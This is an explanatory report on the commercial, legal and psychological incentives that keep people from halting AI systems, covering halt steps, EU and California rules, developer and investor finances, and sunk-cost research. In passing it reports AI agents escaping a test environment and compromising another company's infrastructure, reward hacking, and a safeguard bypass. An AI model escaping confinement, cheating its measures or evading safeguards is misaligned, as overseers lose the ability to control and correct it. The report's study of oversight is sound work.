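# Why the power to shut down an AI system may go unused: commercial, legal and political incentives against halting

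## What it takes to stop an AI system, and when stopping is worth it

An AI system runs on computers that somebody owns, so in principle somebody can stop it. A developer can cut off a model's users, end a training run (the long computation that produces a model), or keep a finished model from release. In this report, a halt is any such deliberate stop, whether partial or complete, temporary or permanent. Plans for keeping advanced AI safe often rely on a halt, and engineers have worked on whether the off switch would function and whether a capable system would resist it. But even a working off switch may go unused by the people entitled to use it.

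A working switch provides only the capability to stop an AI system. Someone must also hold stop authority, the recognised right under law, contract or company rules to order a halt, and be willing to give the order.

The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses an escalator accident to illustrate the gap between being able to stop a machine and doing so. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about the campaign's effect, but riders had the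 button and the right to press it both times.

Trained professionals also often fail to stop when they should. When an aircraft's approach is unstable (for example, too fast or too high), the pilot is supposed to break off the landing and go around. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project which found that pilots do this in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

Steve Newman wrote *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, published in Second Thoughts, soon after the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Newman saw the dismissal as a red shutdown button that worked until the board "was pressured into unpushing it". He argues more generally that shareholders, staff and customers each lose something definite when a system is shut down, while the benefit, avoiding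 an unknown chance of an unknown disaster, is spread across everyone on Earth. The person who decides whether to halt the system usually works alongside those who would lose from it. A successful halt also produces no evidence that it was needed. If NASA had postponed the Challenger launch in 1986, for example, no explosion would have proved the worried engineers right.

A reader disagreed with Newman in a comment beneath the essay, arguing that the board lost because it never gave a real reason, and that people would accept shutting down an AI if they were given one. This is a fair objection to using OpenAI as evidence, since an unexplained dismissal is a poor comparison for stopping a dangerous machine. The objection is weaker against the argument about costs, because early warnings about an AI system will seldom come with reasons that everyone accepts.

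### The five steps of a halt

Halting an AI system takes five steps. Someone notices a warning, someone judges whether the danger is real, someone with the authority to stop the system decides whether to do so, engineers carry out the decision, and the halt holds despite pressure to reverse it.

It can be hard to notice that an AI system needs to be stopped. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that take actions on computers with little supervision) escaped their test environment, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. By Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

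People who notice the same warning can still interpret it differently. In June 2026 the US government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 as grounds for suspending access. Anthropic called the same bypass narrow and already known. Newman adds that the arguments for and against stopping are rarely evenly matched, because whoever runs a system has long since absorbed the reasons for keeping it on, while the reason for stopping it is new, confusing and easy to discount.

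People may correctly judge that an AI system should be shut down and still not decide to do it. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that an AI that lets people switch it off protects them only if they can tell when to do so and then act on it, and that they "may be tempted to continue reaping the benefits". Perhaps more often, they put off the decision. In 2022, NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as bad weather approached, because moving it indoors would have meant a long delay. According to Newman, managers kept finding hope in the forecasts until it was too late to move the rocket.

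Stopping a widely used model can mean shutting down many services at more than one company. Newman estimated that to switch off GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT, several separate services for software developers, and an unknown number of internal experiments. Microsoft ran its own copies and would have had to act too. A halt can also affect more people than the order covers. The June 2026 directive barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

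Finally, the halt has to last. In 2016, Microsoft turned off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release, once Twitter users had taught it to produce objectionable content, then accidentally switched it back on during testing a week later. Deliberate restarts are the larger worry. Conitzer explores giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, so that a system strong enough to escape its confinement would use that strength to turn itself off. This safeguard is pointless if people restart the system at once and make shutdown only a little harder to reach. A restart need not be a failure, however. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

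A shutdown that depends on five successive steps can easily fail. If each step had a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one had, to use an invented figure, the whole sequence would succeed only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and roughly two in five real dangers would continue. Better engineering mainly helps people carry out the order, and clearer authority mainly helps settle who may give it. Willingness affects nearly everything else: how hard people look for warnings, how they interpret them, whether they decide to stop the system, and how long they stand by that decision.

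### Kinds of halt

Halts differ a good deal in what they stop. The cases below come from Perez, except the OpenAI dismissal, which Second Thoughts describes.

| Kind of halt | What stops | What carries on | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing an update | The newest version | An earlier version | In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back training of Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model scores well by cheating the measure |
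| Withdrawing a model | Use of a released model | The developer's other models | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| Stopping a training run | Work on a model in development | Products already on sale | In April 2026 Anthropic froze environments it used for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward |
| Holding back a release | Public access to a new model | Older products | OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, under protest |
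| Removing the leadership | Nothing directly | Every system, until new leaders order otherwise | OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 |

Removing a company's leadership can stop an AI system only indirectly. It belongs on the list because a board does not run the servers, and the OpenAI board's main means of control was replacing the chief executive.

Many halts are partial. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. Small halts can also go undisclosed for months. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback and April freeze only at the end of August, so the public record probably overstates the share of halts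 that are large and dramatic.

### What the law asks for

Most law on stopping AI systems deals with the ability to stop them. In the European Union's AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those whose uses the Act treats as a serious threat to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that lets its human overseers interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The clause does not specify when they should do so.

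Article 26(5) requires deployers, the organisations that put high-risk systems to use, to halt that use in some circumstances. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has "reason to consider" that a system may present a risk even when the deployer follows the instructions must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. The same article requires overseers to have "competence, training and authority", so a stop switch alone is not enough. However, the deployer judges for itself whether it has reason to worry, and it suspends only its own use, while other customers continue to use the system.

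Perez points out that no public authority can invoke either the button or the deployer's suspension. Authorities can instead order a system withdrawn from the market or recalled. The Commission can require the same of providers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

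California nearly adopted a broader rule in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar capability for their customers' models.

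The bill addressed developers' willingness to halt indirectly. It would have required a developer to describe in detail the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown, and to follow its protocol as written. The Attorney General could have sued for an injunction. A separate clause would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. However, each developer would have written its own shutdown conditions, and one reluctant to halt would have had strong reason to make them hard to meet. Newsom (2024), the state's governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of actual risk and could give the public "a false sense of security", but he did not object to the shutdown duty.

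Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the European law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide a way to stop a system in operation.

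The count is rough and could be too low or too high. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, aimed at users in distress, and without them the figure is seven out of 27. California is among the seven only because it requires revoking the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-made content, which is very different from stopping a dangerous machine. The survey also excludes general law, which can still take AI systems offline, as the June 2026 export-control directive did to Anthropic's models.

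Company policies have a similar gap. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, publish safety frameworks that set out which safeguards a given capability requires and when the company would hold back a model. According to Perez, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one that is already running.

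Newman's remedies went further than most of these rules. He wanted an independent body, probably a government one, to decide when to shut a system down, much as a range safety officer decides when to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. He also asked for unambiguous criteria, rehearsals, and keeping advanced AI out of critical systems so that switching it off stays bearable. Even with these measures, he thought "we can always shut it down" was an extremely questionable safety plan.

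### When a halt is worth its cost

Not every unpressed button is a mistake. An escalator that stops dead can injure its riders, and Senate Bill 1047 told developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A simple rule compares the two sides. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm a halt would prevent if it is, and C the cost of halting. Carrying on costs p × H on average. Halting costs C whether or not the danger was real. A halt is therefore worth ordering when

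p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H.

The ratio C / H is the halting threshold. A decision-maker who follows the rule prefers to halt when the probability of real danger is higher than this ratio.

In a hypothetical case, a model earns $100 million a day, so a ten-day halt costs $1 billion. If the danger is real, the halt prevents $50 billion of harm. Halting is therefore worth it when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 2 percent. The expected harm is $500 million at a probability of 1 percent, which does not justify the halt, and $2.5 billion at 5 percent, which does.

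With a threshold this low, someone who applies the rule correctly can look wrong nearly every time. Suppose there are fifty separate warnings, each with exactly a 2 percent chance of being real. Halting for all of them costs $50 billion and prevents, on average, one $50 billion disaster, so the halts break even, as expected at the threshold. The other 49 halts are, on average, false alarms.

The rule depends on accurate estimates of H and C. H includes only the harm that the halt prevents, so an unreliable procedure lowers it. At the earlier illustration's 59 percent success rate and the same cost, H falls to about $29.5 billion and the threshold rises to about 3.4 percent. Lost revenue is a crude measure of C because a customer who can switch to a rival model loses little, while a hospital that cannot switch may lose far more than it pays.

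The probability, p, is the hardest part to estimate because there is no long record of AI disasters to draw on. The larger the harm, the more the answer depends on p. If H were $5 trillion, the threshold would be 0.02 percent, and no one can reliably tell a danger of 0.01 percent from one of 0.03 percent. A sceptic can fairly object that following the rule would then mean halting for almost any frightening story. I think instead that the arithmetic settles little for very large harms, and people still have to argue about how much a particular warning should change their estimate of p.

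The 2 percent in the example is society's threshold, because it is based on the total cost and harm, whoever bears them. A company that counts only its own losses uses different values for H and C and gets a different threshold.

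## Who loses money when a model is switched off

A developer loses revenue from the first hour of a halt. The finances Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public in November 2026 give a good idea of how much. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). At that rate of about $185 million a day, switching off every model for ten days would cost about $1.85 billion in sales, nearly twice the $1 billion in the hypothetical case above.

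The true loss could be smaller, because a developer that stops running a model can also stop renting some of the computers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links Anthropic's third-quarter loss to short-term computing, which a company can drop fairly quickly. A company still has to pay for capacity it booked years ahead. The loss could also be larger if customers leave for a rival and never return.

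Anthropic could afford a short halt. On 30 June it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Its operating costs in the third quarter were roughly $17.6 billion, so these reserves would cover nearly two years of costs with no revenue, if costs stopped growing. Ten days' sales equal about 1.4 percent of the reserves.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gives some evidence of what a real halt costs. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected the government's order to have a chilling effect, saying OpenAI would think twice about its next release for fear of losing billions in revenue. Yet Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the quarter that included the withdrawal, and its revenue rose by nearly half in the next quarter. Growth did slow, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic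 Files Its S-1*, attributes to unpopular models, a strong competitor and problems with Fable's data retention. The halt was a mild test because it lasted less than a month, customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, and the government had ordered it.

Cutting off only the customers who misuse a model also costs the developer money. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. Its revenue for that period was about $33 billion, so those customers brought in between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

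### Business customers and their contracts

When a model is halted, a company that has built a product on it is harmed as soon as that product stops working. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, describes the programming tool Claude Code as so deeply embedded in customers' software pipelines and compliance procedures that they would not switch to a better rival model. This benefits Anthropic's shareholders, but it also means that customers cannot leave quickly during a halt, so they have more reason to complain and are less able to carry out a threat to go elsewhere.

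Complaints from the largest customers also matter much more than others. More than 11,900 customers pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and about 250 pay more than $10 million. By Dina's account, the top five brought in about a quarter of revenue over nine months, an average of more than $1.6 billion each. Any of these five can expect to take a complaint directly to the chief executive.

Customers who worry about AI may still oppose a halt. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives the example of someone choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. This person believes that such systems are gradually taking power from humanity and is bothered by it, but one purchase saves $9,900 and adds almost nothing to the problem. A business deciding whether to support a halt faces much the same choice.

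Large customers have less power under their contracts than their size suggests. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let it suspend access when it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services, when the law forbids it to supply them, or when one of its suppliers cuts it off. The June 2026 directive plainly falls under the legal ground. The terms less clearly cover a halt over danger to outsiders, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid may pose no risk to Anthropic's services. A customer could argue that such a suspension was a breach, but would have little to gain, because the terms exclude lost profits and limit most damages to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. OpenAI's business terms set a similar limit.

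Some customers also buy a promise of uptime, the share of time that a service works. OpenAI has offered 99.9 percent uptime to customers who pay in advance for reserved capacity. That allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a ten-day halt would cut uptime to 67 percent. The usual remedy for missing the target is a credit against the bill. Under a hypothetical contract with a 25 percent credit, a customer that pays $1 million a month would get a $250,000 credit, however much business it had lost.

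So a developer working under standard terms can usually halt a model without owing its customers much. But large customers negotiate their own contracts, and a halt could lead them to ask for stronger protections. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus for investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could similarly lead customers to delay buying or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). If a developer agreed to such protections after one halt, the next halt would cost it more.

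### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Members of the public negotiate no such contracts, but they have forced a developer to restore a model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the standard model, from ChatGPT. Users protested at once. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its warmer manner and described losing it as a bereavement. Within about a day Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within the week.

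The protesters had little financial leverage, since a basic subscription cost $20 a month and most users did not pay. But there were many of them, and they grieved very publicly at a time when OpenAI wanted attention for its new model, and restoring the old one cost little.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. This time it gave two weeks' notice and explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That was still several hundred thousand people, and many of them objected. By then, families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had played a part in suicides. Most of the users campaigning to keep the model were not among the people it had allegedly harmed.

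OpenAI made both withdrawals to simplify its products, not to stop an urgent danger, and it had a newer model to offer in exchange. The 2025 reversal shows how quickly customers can press a developer, even when they lose only a familiar version of a service, but it does not prove that OpenAI would have given way if GPT-4o had been dangerous. The second withdrawal succeeded after most users had moved to a replacement and the rest had received a warning, and a developer may not have time for either in an emergency.

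### Cloud partners and lenders

The companies that supply a developer's computers often also own part of it. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic's computing, and the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that each holds a stake in the company worth more than $100 billion. Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD were among the companies that agreed to invest a further $26 billion when Anthropic went public.

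If a model were halted, a partner that both owns a stake in Anthropic and sells it computing power could see its stake lose value the same day. Its income from computing would hold up for longer, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion due before September 2027. The partner's main business would suffer only if the halt lasted long enough to threaten those payments.

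Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by strategic business partners. These partners can't use those shares to outvote management, so their influence comes from what they sell. A developer that needs more computing power every year has to consider how its suppliers would view a halt and what they would charge in the next contract.

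Five cloud companies, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, have also committed a total of more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to an October 2026 Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion and Meta for more than $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not yet begun, some of them 30 years long, and the other $1.9 trillion is for various orders. The total is only a rough measure of exposure to AI, because the companies report their commitments differently and some of the money is for things like Meta's consumer hardware and Amazon's content deals. Still, the companies have promised a lot of money on the assumption that demand for AI will keep growing.

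According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that large technology companies will borrow more than $305 billion through bond sales in 2026 to pay for AI, more than double the previous year's amount. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with sound credit ratings.

Lenders have little reason to fear a short halt. They receive fixed payments, so ten days without a model costs them nothing as long as the borrower keeps paying. They would lose money if a halt lasted long enough to make the borrower default, and smaller companies that build data centres on credit would probably default well before Alphabet would. Lenders also put pressure on borrowers slowly, by charging more for the next loan or refusing to make it.

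A long halt might hurt lenders who had never dealt with the developer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that the financing of AI has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so that stress in one area is more likely to spread to another. In one circular arrangement, Google invests in Anthropic, Anthropic commits to buying computing from suppliers that include Google, and Google's parent raises money to build more computing capacity. If Anthropic's sales stopped for long, all of these commitments would look less safe at once.

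The Bank did not discuss halts, but its report gives reasons to worry about both halting AI systems and leaving them running. The Bank also says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, and it treats the resulting cyber and operational risks as a growing threat to the financial system. Lenders could therefore lose more money from an uncontrolled agent than from a halted one.

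### Shareholders and staff

Shareholders can lose more from a halt than the developer loses in sales. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion. They closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of about $1.6 trillion. A 1 percent fall from that price would cost shareholders about $16 billion, almost nine times the sales lost in a complete ten-day halt. The two losses should not be added together, because the share price already reflects expected sales.

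Whether a halt would move the price that much depends on what investors conclude from it. Losing ten days' sales would barely matter to a company of this value, but a halt might persuade investors that the model will never return, or that regulators will restrict the next one. Investors are also used to large swings. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day, so they lost about 13 percent before the close without any halt.

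Ordinary shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. Its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. Investors can press the company mainly because it wants more of their money. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, writes that the big AI companies need further investment because revenue is not keeping pace with spending. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Those reserves would easily fund Anthropic through a short halt, but they cover only about 15 percent of its spending commitments, and it must get the rest from customers, lenders or investors.

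Analysts already treat caution as a financial risk. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Index funds and workplace pension plans could also give ordinary savers a stake in Anthropic, as Revell notes in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026). Many savers would then each lose a little money in a halt.

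Staff have much more at stake individually, because frontier developers pay them partly in shares. Second Thoughts notes that senior OpenAI employees were close to a multi-million-dollar payout when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Share sales have since grown much larger. Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic's employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026).

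Such sales leave a shareholder with less to lose from a halt, but anyone still waiting to sell has a strong reason to want it postponed until afterwards. If an Anthropic employee's shares were worth $10 million at the first day's close and the employee sold the permitted tenth, a halt that then cut the price by 10 percent would mean a loss of $900,000 on the rest. OpenAI's staff may soon be in the same position, since the company has filed confidentially for a listing it expects in 2027.

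Staff can put pressure on their employer by threatening to leave, because a developer is not worth much without its researchers. At Anthropic they also have some formal power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Yet employees will not always act to protect the value of their shares. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that some people inside the company fear its technology could be catastrophic, and they might threaten to leave if the company refused to halt.

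### The company's threshold and society's

All these losses fall on the developer or on people who can pressure it, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on strangers. In the running example, a halt is worthwhile for society once the chance of disaster exceeds 2 percent. If the company bears the whole $1 billion cost of the halt but only 10 percent of the $50 billion harm, or $5 billion, its own threshold is $1 billion divided by $5 billion, or 20 percent.

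When the chance of real danger is between 2 and 20 percent, the company prefers to carry on although society would be better off if it stopped. At 10 percent, for example, carrying on costs society $5 billion on average and the company $500 million, compared with $1 billion for a halt. This can happen even if nobody in the company is careless or misjudges the danger.

In general, the company's threshold is society's threshold divided by the share of the harm that the company bears.

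| Share of the $50 billion harm borne by the company | Company's halting threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 2% | 100% |
| Less than 2% | None: it carries on even if the danger is certain |

The same reasoning applies to individuals who care about the outcome. AI Impacts imagines someone who must choose between deploying the largest model yet and calling off the project, and who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model threatens humanity. The person values humanity's future a great deal, but not ten times as much as their own career, which calling off the project would badly damage. If it would end their career, they would call off the project only if they thought the chance was above 10 percent, far higher than their estimate of 1 percent.

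A company can also be too ready to halt, because some of the cost of halting falls on others. If the halt in the example cost customers a further $2 billion, society's threshold would rise to 6 percent. A company that ignored its customers would still have a threshold of 20 percent, so the gap between the two would narrow. If the company bore the entire harm and still ignored its customers, its threshold would be only 2 percent, and it would halt too often. Pressure from customers can therefore be useful, because it makes the company count a real cost, but the possible victims of a disaster seldom press as hard.

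Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is slightly unfair, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. But that purpose gave Anthropic a legal reason to work out in detail what could go wrong for its shareholders, and no equivalent reason to do so for the public.

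### Would a disaster ruin the company anyway?

One reply is that a company has a strong reason to avoid a disaster, because the disaster would destroy it too. For a company as valuable as Anthropic, this is a serious argument. If a $50 billion disaster were certain to wipe out $1.6 trillion of shareholder value, a $1 billion halt would be worth ordering even if the probability of disaster were only 0.06 percent. The company would then be more cautious than society needs it to be, and the 10 percent in the example would be far too low.

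The argument weakens if the halt itself frightens investors. Suppose a halt would cut the share price by 5 percent and a disaster would cut it to zero. Shareholders then do better with a halt only if the chance of disaster is above 5 percent. If half of all such disasters would leave the company's value intact, that threshold rises to 10 percent. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so shareholders who would be wiped out either way lose the same amount whether a disaster does $50 billion of damage or $5 trillion.

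The people who decide whether to halt a model may not expect to bear the losses from a disaster either. Executives can sell their shares before a slow danger becomes obvious, and a company may hope that nobody traces the harm to its model. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell where the July 2026 intrusion had come from. A developer may also believe that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, in which case halting would not save it.

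Reputation narrows the gap when customers can see what went wrong, quickly learn who was responsible and switch to another supplier. Business buyers who value reliability may punish a company even for a near miss. Reputation narrows the gap much less when harms emerge over years or involve several companies' models.

Legal liability can close the gap if the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the company in the example would expect to pay $25 billion and its threshold would be 4 percent. The limits in customer contracts generally do not bind outside victims, who could therefore claim more than customers can. But no company can pay out more than it has. Anthropic's reserves would cover a $50 billion judgment but less than 3 percent of a $5 trillion one, and selling new shares after such a disaster would raise very little.

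Insurance could give a developer a reason to act on risks before harm occurs, if insurers charged more for dangerous models or refused to cover a company that ignored warnings. A fixed premium would discourage halting, because the insurer would pay for the disaster while the developer still paid for the halt. Cover for the largest harms may not exist. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, which Nolan quotes, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Liability and insurance can therefore bring a company's threshold for halting close to society's for harms of tens of billions of dollars that are traceable to its model. For harms in the trillions, most of the loss would still fall on people with no say in the decision to halt.

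## Past spending and the habit of waiting for more evidence

A developer deciding whether to halt a model is right to count the future revenue it would lose. It may also be tempted to count the money it spent building the model, which is gone whether it halts or not. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, and in principle it should not affect the decision.

Suppose a developer has spent $900 million on a training run and needs another $100 million to finish it. If it expects the finished model to earn $80 million, it should stop, because finishing would lose a further $20 million. If it expects $3 billion, stopping would sacrifice $2.9 billion, which is a real cost of halting. The $900 million is gone in both cases and shouldn't affect the decision. But it is the reason so little remains to be paid, so a developer that says "we have come too far to stop" is sometimes right to continue,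 because the remaining cost is small compared with what the model is expected to earn.

People who count sunk costs require a higher chance of danger before they halt a system. In the running example, someone who added $4 billion of past training costs to the $1 billion cost of the halt would wait until the chance of real danger reached 10 percent instead of 2 percent.

### Experiments on sunk costs

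Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The $10 million project was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the rest of the money. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed putting $1 million into the same plane, with the rival's already on sale, only 10 of 60 students agreed. In a further test, students who imagined having already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 percent, compared with 34 percent among those who had not.

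Those decisions were imaginary, but the same researchers found a smaller effect with real money. They gave randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount and counted how many tickets each person used. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, and those with discounts used about 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season, and the sample was only 54 people.

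Arkes and Blumer think people continue because stopping would make them look wasteful. In another of their scenarios, a bankrupt competitor offers a printing company a superior press for $10,000. About 77 percent of students said they would buy it if the company had just spent $200,000 on trucks, but only 53 percent would if it had just spent that money on a press of its own. By the same logic, a developer that has just launched an expensive model might resist replacing it with a safer one.

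Companies can exploit this reluctance. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, because once the steel and concrete were in the ground "no one in their right mind will stop us". He may have been right for a better reason than the money already spent, because a nearly finished plant is cheap to complete.

Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested whether people persist more when the original decision was their own. Business students played an executive who gave $10 million to one of a struggling company's two divisions. They then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students whose chosen division had done badly gave it 64.8 percent of the new money, or about $13 million, while those whose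 division had done well gave it 46.0 percent. Students who had not made the first choice gave less to a failing division than those who had. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible for it.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that Staw's students could not work out which division would earn more from the new money. Giving more to the failing division was therefore not clearly a mistake.

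The finding has also been hard to repeat. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven versions with 365 students, using decisions about advertising and product design. On average, students gave their original choice 54 percent of the money after bad news and 55 percent after good news. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's own scenario with 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more to successful projects, whether or not they had made the first decision themselves. The study left out a step that might have strengthened commitment, in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first choice. But Armstrong and colleagues kept that step and still found no escalation.

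Other results are more favourable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for his result. Jackson and colleagues (2018) cite a 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which found strong evidence that people commit more to a course of action after spending money or time on it. However, meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect because journals have tended to prefer positive results. There is fairly good evidence that past spending makes people more likely to continue, but only weak evidence that personal responsibility strengthens this effect.

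### From students to AI executives

If personal responsibility does matter, the heads of frontier developers bear a lot of it. Many of them founded their companies, chose to build the models, and have defended that choice to investors ever since. Scrapping a model would look like admitting that the money spent on it was wasted. A ten-day pause leaves the model intact, so sunk costs should make executives less reluctant to pause it than to scrap it.

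One remedy is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the first. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions. But the new decision-maker may still be influenced by what others have already invested. Białek and colleagues describe research in which people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake if somebody else had put time, effort and money into it.

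Past mistakes may also affect the decision to halt. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected managers' later tendency to stick with failing projects differently from having dropped a promising one too soon. An executive who once halted a model over a false alarm might therefore treat the next warning differently, even if nobody blamed them for the first halt.

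None of these experiments involved AI developers, and most concerned projects that were losing money. A dangerous AI model may be very profitable, in which case its developer has no loss to recover and future revenue is enough to explain why it carries on. Sunk costs probably matter more for an unfinished model, which has cost a great deal and earned nothing. Even then, developers sometimes discard work they have paid for, as Anthropic did with recent training when it rolled back Mythos Preview in February 2026. Developers' internal records could provide better evidence, for example by showing whether the teams that trained a model took warnings about it less seriously than other teams did.

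### One more day of testing

A company can also fail to halt an AI system by repeatedly asking for more time to decide. Second Thoughts gives the example of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the mayor of New Orleans resisted ordering a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived. More than 70,000 people were unable to leave, and hundreds died.

Suppose a danger is real and has a 1 percent chance of causing disaster each day. The chance of disaster over n days is

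1 − 0.99ⁿ.

One day's delay carries a 1 percent risk, which is easy to accept. The risk rises to about 7 percent over a week, 26 percent over thirty days, and 50 percent over sixty-nine days.

Waiting can still be the right choice if it brings better evidence. In the running example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, halting today costs $1 billion, and a test will give a definite answer tomorrow. The developer can wait and halt only if the test confirms the danger. The extra day adds $50 million of expected harm (10% × 1% × $50 billion), and the roughly 10 percent chance of having to halt anyway adds about $100 million. Waiting therefore costs about $150 million on average, far less than halting at once.

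If the test took thirty days, the expected harm would rise to $1.3 billion and the total cost of waiting to about $1.4 billion, so halting immediately would be better. The two options cost the same when the test takes about twenty days.

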